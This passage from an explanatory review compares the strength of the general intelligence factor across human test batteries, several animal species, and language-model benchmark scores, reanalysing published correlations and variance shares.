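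Short batteries agree less well. UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 adults, gives participants brief, unsupervised touchscreen tests. Fawns-Ritchie and Deary gave these tests to 160 people, who also took a set of standard tests with a trained examiner. The first principal components of the two batteries correlated at 0.83. Measurement error probably explains part of the lower correlation, because Johnson's method removes it and a correlation between component scores does not. But the participants were aged 40 to 80, and their age differences may have raised the correlation by affecting scores on both batteries.

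The original UK Biobank tests took only about five minutes. An earlier analysis of four of them found that the first component accounted for 40 percent of the variance. With only four tests, that share means the average correlation was at most 0.20, about half the value for a full battery, even though the share itself looks like the standard human result.

Two test batteries could agree perfectly on the general factor and still differ in the percentage of variance it explains. A long verbal battery and a long mixed battery might rank people in nearly the same order, but the factor would explain a higher percentage of the variance in the verbal battery. Johnson's results support the idea of a common human general factor, but the percentage it explains depends on the tests used.

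### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

The correlations also seem to be weaker among people of higher ability. Spearman reported in 1927 that the average correlation between twelve tests was 0.47 among 78 children of normal ability and 0.78 among 22 he classed as "defective". Psychologists call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Spearman thought of the general factor as a kind of mental energy, and argued that the more of it a person has, the less a further increase helps.

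In 1989, Detterman and Daniel again found that tests correlate less strongly among people of higher ability, using data from the Wechsler scales for adults and children. The average correlation between tests was about 0.7 among people with IQs below 78. It fell with each step up in ability, to about 0.4 among people with IQs above 122. This difference is almost as large as the difference in average correlation between broad human batteries and language models.

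A difference in the range of ability is unlikely to explain this result. A narrow range lowers correlations, but both groups should have a similar range because the cut-offs of 78 and 122 are equally far from the average IQ of 100. The design of the tests could explain it. If the questions separate weak performers more finely than strong ones, correlations will be lower in the high-IQ group even if the abilities are equally related in both groups.

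Later studies that did not split their samples into groups also support the law. Elliot Tucker-Drob (2009) fitted a model to data from a nationally representative American sample, letting the general factor's influence on each ability change gradually with the factor's level. The general factor accounted for about 75 percent of the variation in seven abilities among adults with very low IQs, and about 30 percent among those with very high IQs. A meta-analysis by Blum and Holling found a smaller effect, with the average correlation falling by about 0.15 for every 30-point rise in a sample's average IQ. At that rate, the correlation would fall by 0.30 over 60 points, which matches the drop Detterman and Daniel found between their extreme groups, roughly 60 points apart.

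Not every data set shows the pattern. Facon (2004), in *Are correlations between cognitive abilities highest in low-IQ groups during childhood?*, used the norming sample of a French intelligence scale with seven tests for children aged 4 to 9. He split the children into low and high scorers on one test, compared the correlations among the other six, and repeated this with each test in turn. The correlations did not differ significantly between low and high scorers.

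Moritz Breit and colleagues reviewed this literature in *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022). In *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), Breit, Brunner and colleagues still described the evidence as inconclusive on whether the strength of the general factor changes with ability and on whether it changes with age.

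## General factors in mice, birds, primates and other animals

Published percentages suggest that the general factor is about as strong in animals as in people, but small test batteries can inflate the animal figures. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022), a study of a wild bird, reports that the general factor explains 30 to 60 percent of the variance in recent animal studies and about 40 percent in humans. Many animal studies use only four to six tests and report the share of variance explained by the first principal component, which is high in small batteries even when the tests are barely related. With five tests, a share of 30 percent means that the average correlation between tests (r̄) is at most 0.13, and a share of 60 percent means it is at most 0.50. In a broad human battery, r̄ is slightly above 0.40.

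### Mice

Much of the evidence comes from five learning tasks that Louis Matzel, Stefan Kolata and colleagues have given to mice since 2003. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* describes the tasks. In fear conditioning, a mouse learns that a tone signals an electric shock, and freezes when it hears the tone. In passive avoidance, it learns to stay on a raised platform because stepping off triggers unpleasant light and noise. In the water maze, it learns where to find the platform that lets it escape from a pool. In odour discrimination, it learns to follow a particular smell to food, and in the Lashley III maze, it learns a route. The researchers chose tasks that rely on different senses, movements and motives, so that a mouse with a poor sense of smell, for example, would not do badly on all of them.

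The original experiment, described by Sauce and Matzel (2013) in *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, tested 56 mice from a genetically varied strain, because mice from the usual inbred strains differ too little from one another. Performance correlated positively across the tasks, and one factor accounted for 38 percent of the variance. Later experiments used up to nine tasks, and one analysis covered more than 250 mice. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report that the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 percent of the variance in experiments with the five-task battery.

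If these are principal-component shares, the average correlation r̄ is at most 0.23 to 0.29, about 55 to 70 percent of the value for a broad human battery. If they are common-factor shares, r̄ would be about 0.38 to 0.43, which would match the human value but be far above the average for animals. The mouse result is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 56 animals and five unrelated tests, the first component would rarely account for more than about a third of the variance.

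Other mouse studies give a wider range for the general factor's share of variance, 23 to 44 percent according to Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) in *A Modular Mind*. The low end is barely above 20 percent, the minimum possible with five tests. The range includes work by Michael Galsworthy and colleagues, who in 2002 reported a general factor in mice from a deliberately mixed stock and checked whether confounds could explain it. Locurto and Scanlon (1998) tested two strains and gave their result a narrower name, a "spatial learning factor".

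Amici and colleagues object that nearly all the tasks used to test mice are spatial, although researchers describe them as diverse, and that similar tasks will correlate even if there is no general ability. The objection applies less to Matzel's battery, because it includes fear conditioning and odour discrimination, which don't mainly test navigation.

A maze score can also reflect much besides learning. Sauce and Matzel describe an analysis of mouse behavior in the water maze in which three factors accounted for 81 percent of the differences between animals. A tendency to swim close to the wall accounted for 49 percent, passive floating for 19 percent and memory for only 13 percent. Fear of open water or a habit of floating lowers the correlations between tasks if it affects only one of them, but raises them if it affects several, in which case the resulting factor partly reflects temperament.

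Automated testing may soon provide larger and more uniform samples. *A comprehensive and standardized pipeline for automated profiling of higher cognition* (2025) describes a system that gives mice 11 cognitive tasks in their home cages and records whether each attempt to drink succeeds. Three groups of healthy female mice learned all 11 tasks, and only a few mice failed any of them. This shows that the tasks work, which is necessary before calculating how they correlate.

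### Tamarins, dogs and pigeons

Few studies of other species have tested as many as 56 animals. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, on 11 tasks. In one, a monkey had to reach around a transparent barrier for a piece of breakfast cereal. In another, it had to grab a raisin swinging on a cable tie. In a third, called A-not-B, experimenters placed food behind one screen five times in a row and then, in full view, behind another, to see whether the monkey would still reach for the old place.

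All 11 tasks in Banerjee and colleagues' study loaded positively on a general factor, but the loadings were only 0.25 to 0.54. Their mean square gives a common-factor share of 13 percent, about a third of the 38 percent for American children on the Wechsler tests. The average correlation implied by the loadings is 0.12. A-not-B had the highest loading. Three of the four tasks with the lowest loadings were catching the raisin, tracking other animals and exploring a box, which the researchers thought least clearly measured cognition. They found no group factors, and suggested that measurement noise might have hidden them and lowered the loadings.

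A tamarin's general score correctly predicted which of two tamarins would do better on a task 64.5 percent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, but the general scores came from the same data, so they would predict somewhat better than that even if the tasks were unrelated. Only 2.4 percent of 10,000 simulations with random scores beat the real result, so the tamarin general factor is probably real but weak.

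Results in dogs are similar. Arden and Adams (2016) gave 68 border collies four versions of a detour task and two tasks that involved choosing between options. The best model had three narrower factors and a general factor above them. The general factor alone accounted for 17 percent of the variance. A later study, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024), also found a common factor above narrower ones. It describes this factor as only a statistical construct for now, which needs further validation before being treated as a candidate for general intelligence.

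The pigeon study by Flaim and Blaisdell shows how much the results can depend on a single task. The 22 birds, aged 1 to 18 years, pecked at a touchscreen for food. In one task, they learned four arbitrary pairs of pictures, each pairing an animal with a food. In another, they were rewarded for choosing a blue or a yellow circle, and the rewarded colour switched repeatedly. In a third, they had to remember for up to eight seconds whether a circle was red or green. This task gave two measures, how well a bird told the colours apart and how quickly it forgot them. The last task measured how fast the birds pecked a circle that lit up.

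When Flaim and Blaisdell included reaction time in their analysis of pigeons, two components accounted for 36 and 32 percent of the variance. Neither was a general factor, because some tasks loaded negatively on each. Without reaction time, all four remaining measures loaded positively on the first component, which accounted for 44 or 45 percent of the variance, depending on the stage of training. They ran the analysis both ways because decision time in people is related to general ability more consistently than movement time is, and the pigeon task could not separate the two.

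The published correlations are less encouraging than the component share of 44 or 45 percent. r̄ is 0.22 without reaction time and between 0.13 and 0.16 with it. Learning the picture pairs loaded only 0.25 or 0.16 on the supposed general factor, and two of the other three measures came from the same memory task. The pigeon result could also be due to chance, because a component share of 45 percent is close to Krakauer's strict parallel-analysis cut-off for 22 models and four tests.

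Age also complicates the result. Older pigeons tended to do worse at learning the picture pairs, reacting quickly and switching colours. In the analysis with all five measures, the second component correlated with age at about −0.6. Older birds had also usually taken part in more experiments, so the study cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of experience.

The table puts these results on a common scale with those for Australian magpies, whose four tasks gave a component share of 41 percent in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*. For tamarins and border collies, the last column gives the average correlation that the general factor alone would produce. The mouse figure assumes a component share.

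| Animals | Tests or measures | Reported result | r̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 mice | 5 | First factor, 38% | At most 0.23 |
| 22 tamarins | 11 | Common-factor share, 13% | 0.12 |
| 68 border collies | 6 | General-factor share, 17% | At most 0.17 |
| Australian magpies | 4 | Component share, 41% | At most 0.22 |
| 22 pigeons, without reaction time | 4 | Component share, 44–45% | 0.22 |
| 22 pigeons, with reaction time | 5 | Component share, 36% | 0.13–0.16 |

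The reported percentages range from 13 to 45, but the correlations are much more alike, and none is close to the human value. The tamarins appear to have a far weaker general factor than the pigeons mainly because their percentage is a common-factor share from 11 tests, while the pigeons' is a component share from four.

### Species without a general factor

Several studies have found no general factor. The largest discussed here, *Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species* (Henke-von der Malsburg, Kappeler and Fichtel, 2021), tested wild mouse lemurs in Madagascar. The researchers caught 120 grey mouse lemurs and 34 Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs, kept them for a few nights and gave them up to ten cognitive tests, including opening a box of food, learning a maze, pulling a string and reaching into a transparent cylinder from the side. Not every animal took every test,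 but the main analyses included 76 grey mouse lemurs and 19 Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs. The researchers found no general factor within either species.

Errors on the cylinder test, which measures inhibitory control, for instance, had correlations of only −0.15 to 0.08 with measures of innovation, flexibility and learning. Poor measurement may partly explain this, since animals' errors were only weakly consistent when they retook the test. But the spatial memory and persistence tests were more repeatable, so noise does not fully explain why no general factor appeared.

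Wild African striped mice gave an equally negative result. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (2023) found no significant correlations between tasks, and the first component explained only 20.4 percent of the variance. A share this low requires at least five measures, and even with six the average correlation (r̄) would be below 0.05. The paper rejects a general score for these animals.

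Aellen and colleagues (2022) reported no general factor in cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger reef fish. They analysed three tasks, and the three components explained similar shares of the variance, as they would if the tasks were unrelated. A measure of numerical ability also loaded negatively on the first component. With only three tasks, the study is weak evidence about fish in general.

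In song sparrows, researchers extracted two factors, and not every task loaded on the first. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that unreliable scores may explain this, because the birds' performance was inconsistent between years. Amici and colleagues describe the correlations in satin bowerbirds as only partly positive, but cite a positive association across tasks in honey bees.

Studies disagree on whether chimpanzees have a general factor. Herrmann and colleagues tested them on 15 kinds of physical and social problem and found that a single factor was not enough to explain the results. One factor covered the spatial problems, another covered two physical and two social ones, and the rest belonged to neither. William Hopkins and two colleagues tested 99 chimpanzees and did find a general factor. Even within one species, then, the result can depend on the tests, the sample and the method of analysis.

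### The average across animal studies

The meta-analysis by Poirier and colleagues is the most useful summary because it pools correlations instead of percentages. Across 555 correlations between cognitive abilities, the average was 0.185 (95 percent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). That average is less than half the value for a broad human battery, and even the top of the interval is well below 0.40. They concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak.

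The average correlation is consistent with the larger percentages in individual studies. With five tests, an average correlation of 0.185 means that the first component explains 35 percent of the variance, and the ends of the confidence interval give 27 and 43 percent. Most of the mouse results fall in that range.

Weak correlations are also common in earlier bird research. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* (2019) reviewed three studies that had looked for a general ability, each with 15 correlations between tasks. Twenty-six of the 45 correlations were below 0.25. Such studies typically had fewer than 20 animals, so a single correlation this small could easily be due to chance.

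Measurement error lowers the average correlation of 0.185, so it is not a direct estimate of how closely the abilities themselves are related. Animals do not always perform consistently, and *The repeatability of cognitive performance* gathered 44 studies of 25 species on this question. Averaging over species also hides differences between them. For example, if tests correlate at 0.3 in one species and not at all in another, the mean describes neither. But the confidence interval excludes zero, so the positive manifold in animals is probably more than a product of small samples and selective analysis.

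Researchers also disagree about what a general factor in animals would represent. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, accept that recent studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence. They doubt that a statistical factor alone establishes it, particularly in primates, and propose further tests. They also argue that general intelligence is compatible with specialised abilities, some of which animals could acquire through learning.

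### Seven primate species on the same tasks

Amici and colleagues asked how much of primates' performance is general and how much is specific to one kind of problem. They combined data on 99 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. The 17 tasks covered four domains:

- inhibition, such as waiting for a larger reward
- memory for where food was hidden, after 30 seconds or 30 minutes
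- transposition, which meant following food under a cup while the cups changed places
- support, which meant choosing the cloth or string that would bring food within reach.

The statistical model split the variance in underlying performance into three parts. Species differences that applied to every domain accounted for 17 percent, species differences that applied to only one domain accounted for another 17 percent, and error accounted for the remaining 66 percent. Two tasks from different domains share only the general species effect, so in this model they correlate at about 0.17 across the whole sample. Two tasks from the same domain also share the domain effect, so they correlate at about 0.34.

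The ranking of the species changed from one domain to another. Spider monkeys did best on the support tasks, orangutans were unusually good at inhibition, and chimpanzees and bonobos stood out in memory and transposition. The great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall. Amici and colleagues concluded that the primate mind is at least partly modular, and that different skills evolved separately in response to each species' way of life.

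The people who ran the tests could account for the domain effects, because four of the six experimenters worked on only one domain and different people tested different species. When the researchers analyzed only the three monkey species, all tested by the same person, the domain effect fell only slightly, to 13 percent.

The same data contain hardly any general factor within species. In the model that allowed for such a factor, consistent differences between individuals of the same species accounted for about 1 percent of the variance, and differences limited to one domain for another 2 or 3 percent. That implies correlations close to zero between tasks from different domains. But the study was poorly suited to detecting individual differences. Some species had very few animals (there were only five bonobos), and on nine of the 17 tasks each animal had three trials or fewer. A few trials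 from each of many animals can give a fair average for a species but little information about any one animal.

### Behaviour counts from 62 primate species

Comparisons between species give much higher percentages. For the main analysis in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) used published reports instead of testing animals. They searched more than 4,000 articles published over 75 years for four kinds of behaviour in living primates: inventing a new solution to a problem, learning from others, using tools, and extracting hidden or embedded food. They added published counts of tactical deception. They adjusted each count for the number of articles about the species, because some species are studied more than others.

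Each row of their score matrix is a species and each column is a type of behaviour. Across 62 species, the first principal component of the five counts accounted for 65 percent of the variance. A better-known figure of 47 percent comes from a different analysis, which added three measures of how a species lives to the five counts: the variety of foods it eats, the percentage of fruit in its diet and the size of its social groups. That analysis covered only 44 species, although some summaries mistakenly give the 47 percent figure for all 62. Fruit and group size were almost unrelated to the main component.

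Reader and colleagues also repeated the analysis for genera (groups of closely related species) and with an adjustment for shared ancestry. Chimpanzees and bonobos, for example, inherited many traits from a recent common ancestor, so they are not independent evidence. The adjusted analysis therefore compares evolutionary changes on separate branches of the family tree instead of the species themselves.

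| Variables | What the analysis compared | Component share | Highest possible r̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 behaviour counts | Species | 65% | 0.56 |
| 5 behaviour counts | Genera | 75% | 0.69 |
| 5 behaviour counts | Species, adjusted for ancestry | 53% | 0.41 |
| 5 counts plus diet and group size | Species | 47% | 0.39 |
| 5 counts plus diet and group size | Species, adjusted for ancestry | 38% | 0.29 |

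The paper's table of correlations gives an average of 0.60 for the five behaviour counts. This is slightly above the maximum consistent with a 65 percent share, probably because the two results cover slightly different sets of species. Either way, the counts correlate more strongly across species than human tests do across people. Adjusting for ancestry removes much of that difference and leaves an average correlation of at most 0.41, similar to the average in a broad battery of human tests.

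Reports of behaviour measure ability only indirectly, and several biases could produce the correlations. Observers might be readier to see intelligence in apes, but leaving out the great apes gave equivalent results. A single event, such as the invention of a new tool, could count under two headings. The researchers removed such cases except where one of the headings was social learning. The remaining overlaps seem to have had little effect, because social learning correlates with the other four behaviours at 0.62 on average, compared with 0.59 among those four.

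The influence of a few exceptional genera is harder to rule out. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*, three genera (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins) account for 96 percent of recorded cases of primate tool use. When most species score close to zero and a few score very highly, those few can largely determine a correlation. Leaving out the great apes removes two of the three genera but keeps the capuchins. However, the component also predicted how well different primates do in laboratory tests, which counts in its favour.

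Another widely quoted figure, 85 percent, comes from Deaner and colleagues, who combined published laboratory results for 24 primate genera. Amici and colleagues describe it as the share of variance that a single general factor explains. Banerjee and colleagues, who used the same kind of statistical model and included one of its developers, say that in 85 percent of comparisons, genera's general scores correctly predicted which of two would do better. Their equivalent figure for individual tamarins is 64.5 percent. If their description is right, the 85 percent is not comparable to the share of variance that a component explains in people, mice or language models.

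### Within-species and across-species factors

A factor can distinguish species without existing within any of them. Suppose two skills are unrelated among individuals of the same species, but species with a higher average on one skill have an equally high average on the other. If differences between species make up half the variance in each skill, the correlation is zero within every species, 0.5 among all individuals pooled together, and 1 among the species averages. Pooling children of different ages can raise correlations in the same way.

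Averaging also removes noise, which makes correlations between species look stronger. When Amici and colleagues replaced individual results with the rank order of the species, the general species effect rose from 17 to 24 percent and the domain effect from 17 to 32 percent. Averaging may also explain why the share rose from 65 to 75 percent when Reader and colleagues moved from species to genera. Comparing an across-species share with a human one therefore means comparing averages with individual scores.

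Differences within a species can also have different causes from differences between species. Sauce and Matzel give the example of scurvy, which results from a lack of vitamin C. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but all humans carry a mutation that prevents it. The mutation explains why humans can get scurvy when most other mammals don't, while diet explains why some people get it and others don't. Similarly, a feature of the brain could explain why chimpanzees solve more kinds of problem than lemurs do without explaining why one chimpanzee does better than another.

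Researchers disagree about whether the two factors nevertheless have the same source. Reader and colleagues suggest that the human general factor may reflect processes that evolved in ancestors shared with other primates, which would connect differences between species with differences between people. But they urge caution because the measures and levels of comparison differ so much, and they call for more studies within species. Banerjee and colleagues see their tamarin results as support for the connection, arguing that a general factor across species is less likely to be spurious if one also appears among individuals of a single species.

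Amici and colleagues prefer a different explanation for the across-species factor, that separate skills could have evolved together because the same way of life required them all. Living in groups, for instance, might favour both social coordination and reasoning by analogy. Species that needed these skills would do well in many areas, even though no single ability connected the skills. Reader and colleagues accept that their data cannot rule this out, but consider a shared general process the simpler explanation.

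The mouse lemur study by Henke-von der Malsburg and colleagues looked for both kinds of factor and found neither. Grey mouse lemurs, which live in many habitats, were better at opening food boxes and learning the maze. Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs, which live in only a few square kilometres of dry forest, learned faster which shape or position marked the food. The two species differ in what they are good at rather than in overall ability, though a comparison of two species shows little about primates as a whole.

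Reader and colleagues predicted that species with high general scores should do well on every kind of cognitive test. In their data, apes, baboons, macaques and capuchins had the highest scores. In the seven-species comparison, however, capuchins did worse than spider monkeys on inhibition, memory and support tasks, and long-tailed macaques did worse than every other species on inhibition tasks. Spider monkeys, which are not in any of the four high-scoring groups, did better than both on several kinds of task. The tests covered only 27 capuchins, 12 macaques and 18 spider monkeys, but the results fit the view that primate species differ in separate skills better than the view that they differ in a single ability.

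## General factors in language-model benchmark scores

Nearly every study of language models has found a stronger general factor than is usual in people or other animals. Published estimates of the share of variance it explains range from about 50 to 90 percent, partly because the studies used different tests and statistics. Researchers disagree about whether smaller factors exist alongside the general one.

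### The first estimates

The 85 percent figure comes from *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023). Ilić used the scores of all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. The scores covered 60 tests: HellaSwag, ARC Challenge (school science questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and the 57 subjects of MMLU. A model that guesses would get about 25 percent right on most of them. To remove tests too hard for many models, Ilić kept only those on which at least 80 percent of models scored 26 percent or more. His results table has 23 tests, 20 of them MMLU subjects.

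These tests had an average correlation of 0.84, and one common factor accounted for 85.4 percent of the variance. Adding a second factor raised the total only to 87 percent. MMLU's marketing and miscellaneous questions had the highest loadings, at 0.98, and TruthfulQA had the lowest, at 0.57. Parallel analysis suggested two factors, but Ilić kept one because the two correlated at 0.80 and only TruthfulQA loaded mainly on the second.

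He then repeated the analysis with 88 models and ten tests from GLUE, an older set of English-language tasks. In one GLUE task, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in several others it judges whether one sentence follows from another or means the same thing. The average correlation was again 0.84, and the common-factor share was again 85 percent.

Both batteries were narrow, which makes the agreement less impressive. People's scores on twenty multiple-choice quizzes from the same source would probably correlate strongly too. Ilić also drew 20 tests at random from his full set, split them into two batteries of ten, and correlated the batteries' general factors. Over 100 repetitions, the average correlation was 0.99. The result hardly depends on which of these tests a battery includes, but every battery came from the same pool.

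Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reached a different conclusion using more varied tests. They analysed 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from the HELM suite. The tasks included summarising news articles, answering questions about books, solving arithmetic problems, recognising toxic comments and predicting the next word of ordinary text. Correlations between task scores were mostly positive, averaging 0.56.

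Burnell and colleagues found three factors instead of one. Comprehension accounted for 33 percent of the variance, next-word prediction for 31 percent and reasoning for 17 percent. They had rotated the factors, which redistributes the variance so that each factor matches a cluster of tasks, so these shares do not mean that the general factor was weak. With 27 tasks and an average correlation of 0.56, the first principal component would account for at least about 58 percent of the variance before any rotation.

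The three factors are also compatible with a general factor above them. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with next-word prediction and at 0.51 with reasoning. Next-word prediction and reasoning correlated at 0.22, the product of the other two correlations. A general factor almost identical to comprehension would produce this pattern. But 29 models are too few to be sure, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.22 correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

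The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70 out of a maximum of 1, while researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, grouped most of the tasks in the same way. The separate factor for next-word prediction may partly reflect how companies train their models. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50).

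### The failed four-factor model

Ilić and Gignac designed their twelve-test battery to resemble a human one, with three tests in each of four categories from the standard model of human abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. They expected four group factors with a general factor above them. But when they fitted this factor model to the scores of 591 language models, two of the group factors had negative residual variances. A variance cannot be negative, so this usually means that the factor model has the wrong structure for the data.

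The problem is visible in their published correlations, which the table below averages by category. The table's diagonal gives the average correlation between tests in the same category.

| | Fluid reasoning | Mathematics | Reading and writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Reading and writing | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
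| Knowledge | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The three fluid reasoning tests correlate at 0.74 with the knowledge tests but at only 0.55 with one another, the opposite of what we would expect if fluid reasoning were a separate group factor. This is largely because of HellaSwag, which correlates at only 0.45 with one of the other reasoning tests, a set of elementary mathematics questions, but at 0.95 with Winogrande, a reading test in which the model chooses the word that makes sense of a sentence. The reading and knowledge tests are nearly interchangeable.

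There is no sign of a mathematical group factor either. Five of the twelve tests consist of mathematics problems, including two that Ilić and Gignac classed as fluid reasoning. These five correlate at 0.64 both with one another and with the other seven tests. Four of the five are short, so measurement error may be hiding a small group factor.

After the planned model failed, Ilić and Gignac tried models with one and two factors, which also fitted poorly. They then fitted a bifactor model with a general factor for all twelve tests and one group factor for the reading and knowledge tests. It also allowed extra correlations within three pairs of very similar tests, such as European and American history. This model fitted acceptably, and the 66 percent and the omega hierarchical of 0.94 come from it. Because they found it by trial and error on the same data, a new sample would be a fairer test.

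The 66 percent figure excludes variance attributed to the reading and knowledge group factor, so comparing it with the share for a human first factor understates the gap between models and humans. The first component of these twelve tests would account for about 76 percent of the variance, compared with about 45 percent for a broad battery of twelve tests given to humans.

### Newer models and other kinds of test

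Recent studies have found similar results with harder benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The benchmarks covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, long documents, following instructions and using software tools. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from different developers.

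Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the total variance. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, to 0.94 for the science test GPQA Diamond. These loadings imply an average correlation between tests of about 0.75, almost the same as in the twelve-test study, although the models and most of the tests were different.

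Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology. In Raven's matrices, the model must find the missing piece of a pattern. In a test of spatial working memory, it searches boxes for hidden tokens, and in a card-sorting test, it must notice when the sorting rule changes. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, so the general factor seems to extend to some unfamiliar tasks.

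The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. In people, matrix puzzles are a good measure of the general factor. The language-model result is very uncertain, because a correlation from ten models could easily be wrong by 0.5 or more. The test was also very hard for the models, which answered between about 10 and 49 percent of the puzzles correctly. Random guessing would get 12.5 percent right.

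A larger battery, also from Artificial Analysis, gives a slightly higher figure. *One Capability or Many?* uses the company's results from July 2026, when 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so a model can appear more than once. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance. The data probably include many of the models that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed, so the two studies are not fully independent.

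Four of the twelve benchmarks measure economically useful work. GDPval, for example, consists of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench of jobs that a model does by typing commands into a computer. These four correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another and did not form a separate factor.

*One Capability or Many?* also reports a three-factor analysis in which the first factor accounts for 74.5 percent of the variance that the three factors explain together. This figure is easy to mistake for the first factor's share of the total variance. In a one-factor analysis, the same statistic would always be 100 percent.

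A general factor appears in tests of creativity too. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scores 83 models in six areas, such as storytelling. One factor explains 81.5 percent of the variance. Its eigenvalue is 4.89 out of 6, above the parallel-analysis cut-off of 1.53. Each area's score combines results from several sets of tasks, which cancels out some of the noise and raises the correlations between areas. Averaging over individuals has the same effect in comparisons between species.

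The method of marking may also affect the strength of the factor. In the 40 sets of tasks that *AGC-Bench* scores with formulas, the factor accounts for 73.6 percent of the variance. In the 23 sets that language models mark, it accounts for 85.5 percent. Both analyses cover five areas, so these shares correspond to average correlations of at most 0.67 and 0.82. The difference may be because the judges favour the same style in every area, which would make models with that style look more creative in all of them. But the two groups contain different tasks, so the marking may not be the only cause.

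### Smaller factors beneath the general one

The first principal component explains 90 percent of the variance in Krakauer's data, but he found a pattern in the rest. He subtracted the scores this component predicts for each model and correlated what was left. MATH, a set of competition problems, correlated at 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, and Krakauer calls this pair a reasoning cluster. GSM8K and HumanEval, which require carrying out a procedure step by step, correlated at 0.53 and form an execution cluster. MMLU belonged to neither cluster. Correlations between benchmarks in different clusters were mostly strongly negative, reaching −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond.

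The average negative correlation does not support Krakauer's interpretation that models gain one skill at the expense of another, because removing the first component produces negative correlations automatically. All five tests have nearly the same weight in that component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. A model that does better than expected on some tests must therefore do worse than expected on others. If the remainders have equal variance, their average correlation must be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

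The two clusters are more informative, because those particular pairs need not correlate positively. However, they are based on only 19 models and a tenth of the variance. Parallel analysis rejects a second component, but this result was almost inevitable. The second eigenvalue would have to exceed 1.48, and the first is 4.50 out of a total of 5, which leaves only 0.50 for the others.

More tests make smaller factors easier to find. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, using a large sample of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, but individual correlations varied widely. Answering questions about a table of penguins correlated at 0.93 with answering questions about coloured objects, while judging whether statements about sport are plausible correlated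 at 0.11 with working out who is lying in a logic puzzle. Parallel analysis supported five factors.

The size of the largest factor depends on the method. Its eigenvalue in the parallel analysis was 11.70 out of 19, or 62 percent of the total variance. In the five-factor model, it accounted for 72 percent of the variance that all five factors explained. Kearns also ran principal components analyses that each left out one task, and the first component always accounted for at least 73 percent of the variance. Those analyses used raw scores, so tasks on which models differ widely probably counted for more.

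Kearns then applied a transformation that stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent, where raw scores are compressed. Two factors, accounting for 41 and 36 percent of the common variance, replaced the dominant one. A third, accounting for 14 percent, involved similar tasks to the second-largest factor in the earlier analysis, which had accounted for 16 percent. He attributes the loss of the dominant factor to a new statistical model that separates ability from language-model size. But a version of the analysis without model size gave nearly the same shares (41, 37 and 14 percent), so the transformation seems to be the main reason. Both versions allow the factors to correlate with one another, so they could still share a strong general factor.

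The number of factors found also depends on the rule for counting them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses factor analysis to look for separate skills behind benchmark scores. According to *One Capability or Many?*, it found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using the Kaiser criterion and a threshold for the total variance explained. The Kaiser criterion is unreliable, so some of the eight may not be real. But a battery of five or twelve benchmarks is too small to reveal eight separate skills, because a factor usually needs at least three tests to be identifiable.

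Prediction gives another way to check whether one dimension is enough. *One Capability or Many?* hides the scores on one economic benchmark and predicts them from the other eleven, using either one factor or three. With linear methods, the average squared error was 0.037 lower with three factors than with one (95 percent confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. Three factors also worked better for the eight academic benchmarks. Parallel analysis had supported only one factor in the same data, so it seems to have missed some real structure. The gain is small, though, and methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result.

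### Epoch AI's lower figure

Epoch AI found that the first principal component accounts for about half the variance in its benchmark data, which is close to the human figure. A share of 50 percent means that the average correlation between benchmarks is below 0.5, however many benchmarks there are. The average correlation in a broad battery of human tests is slightly above 0.40.

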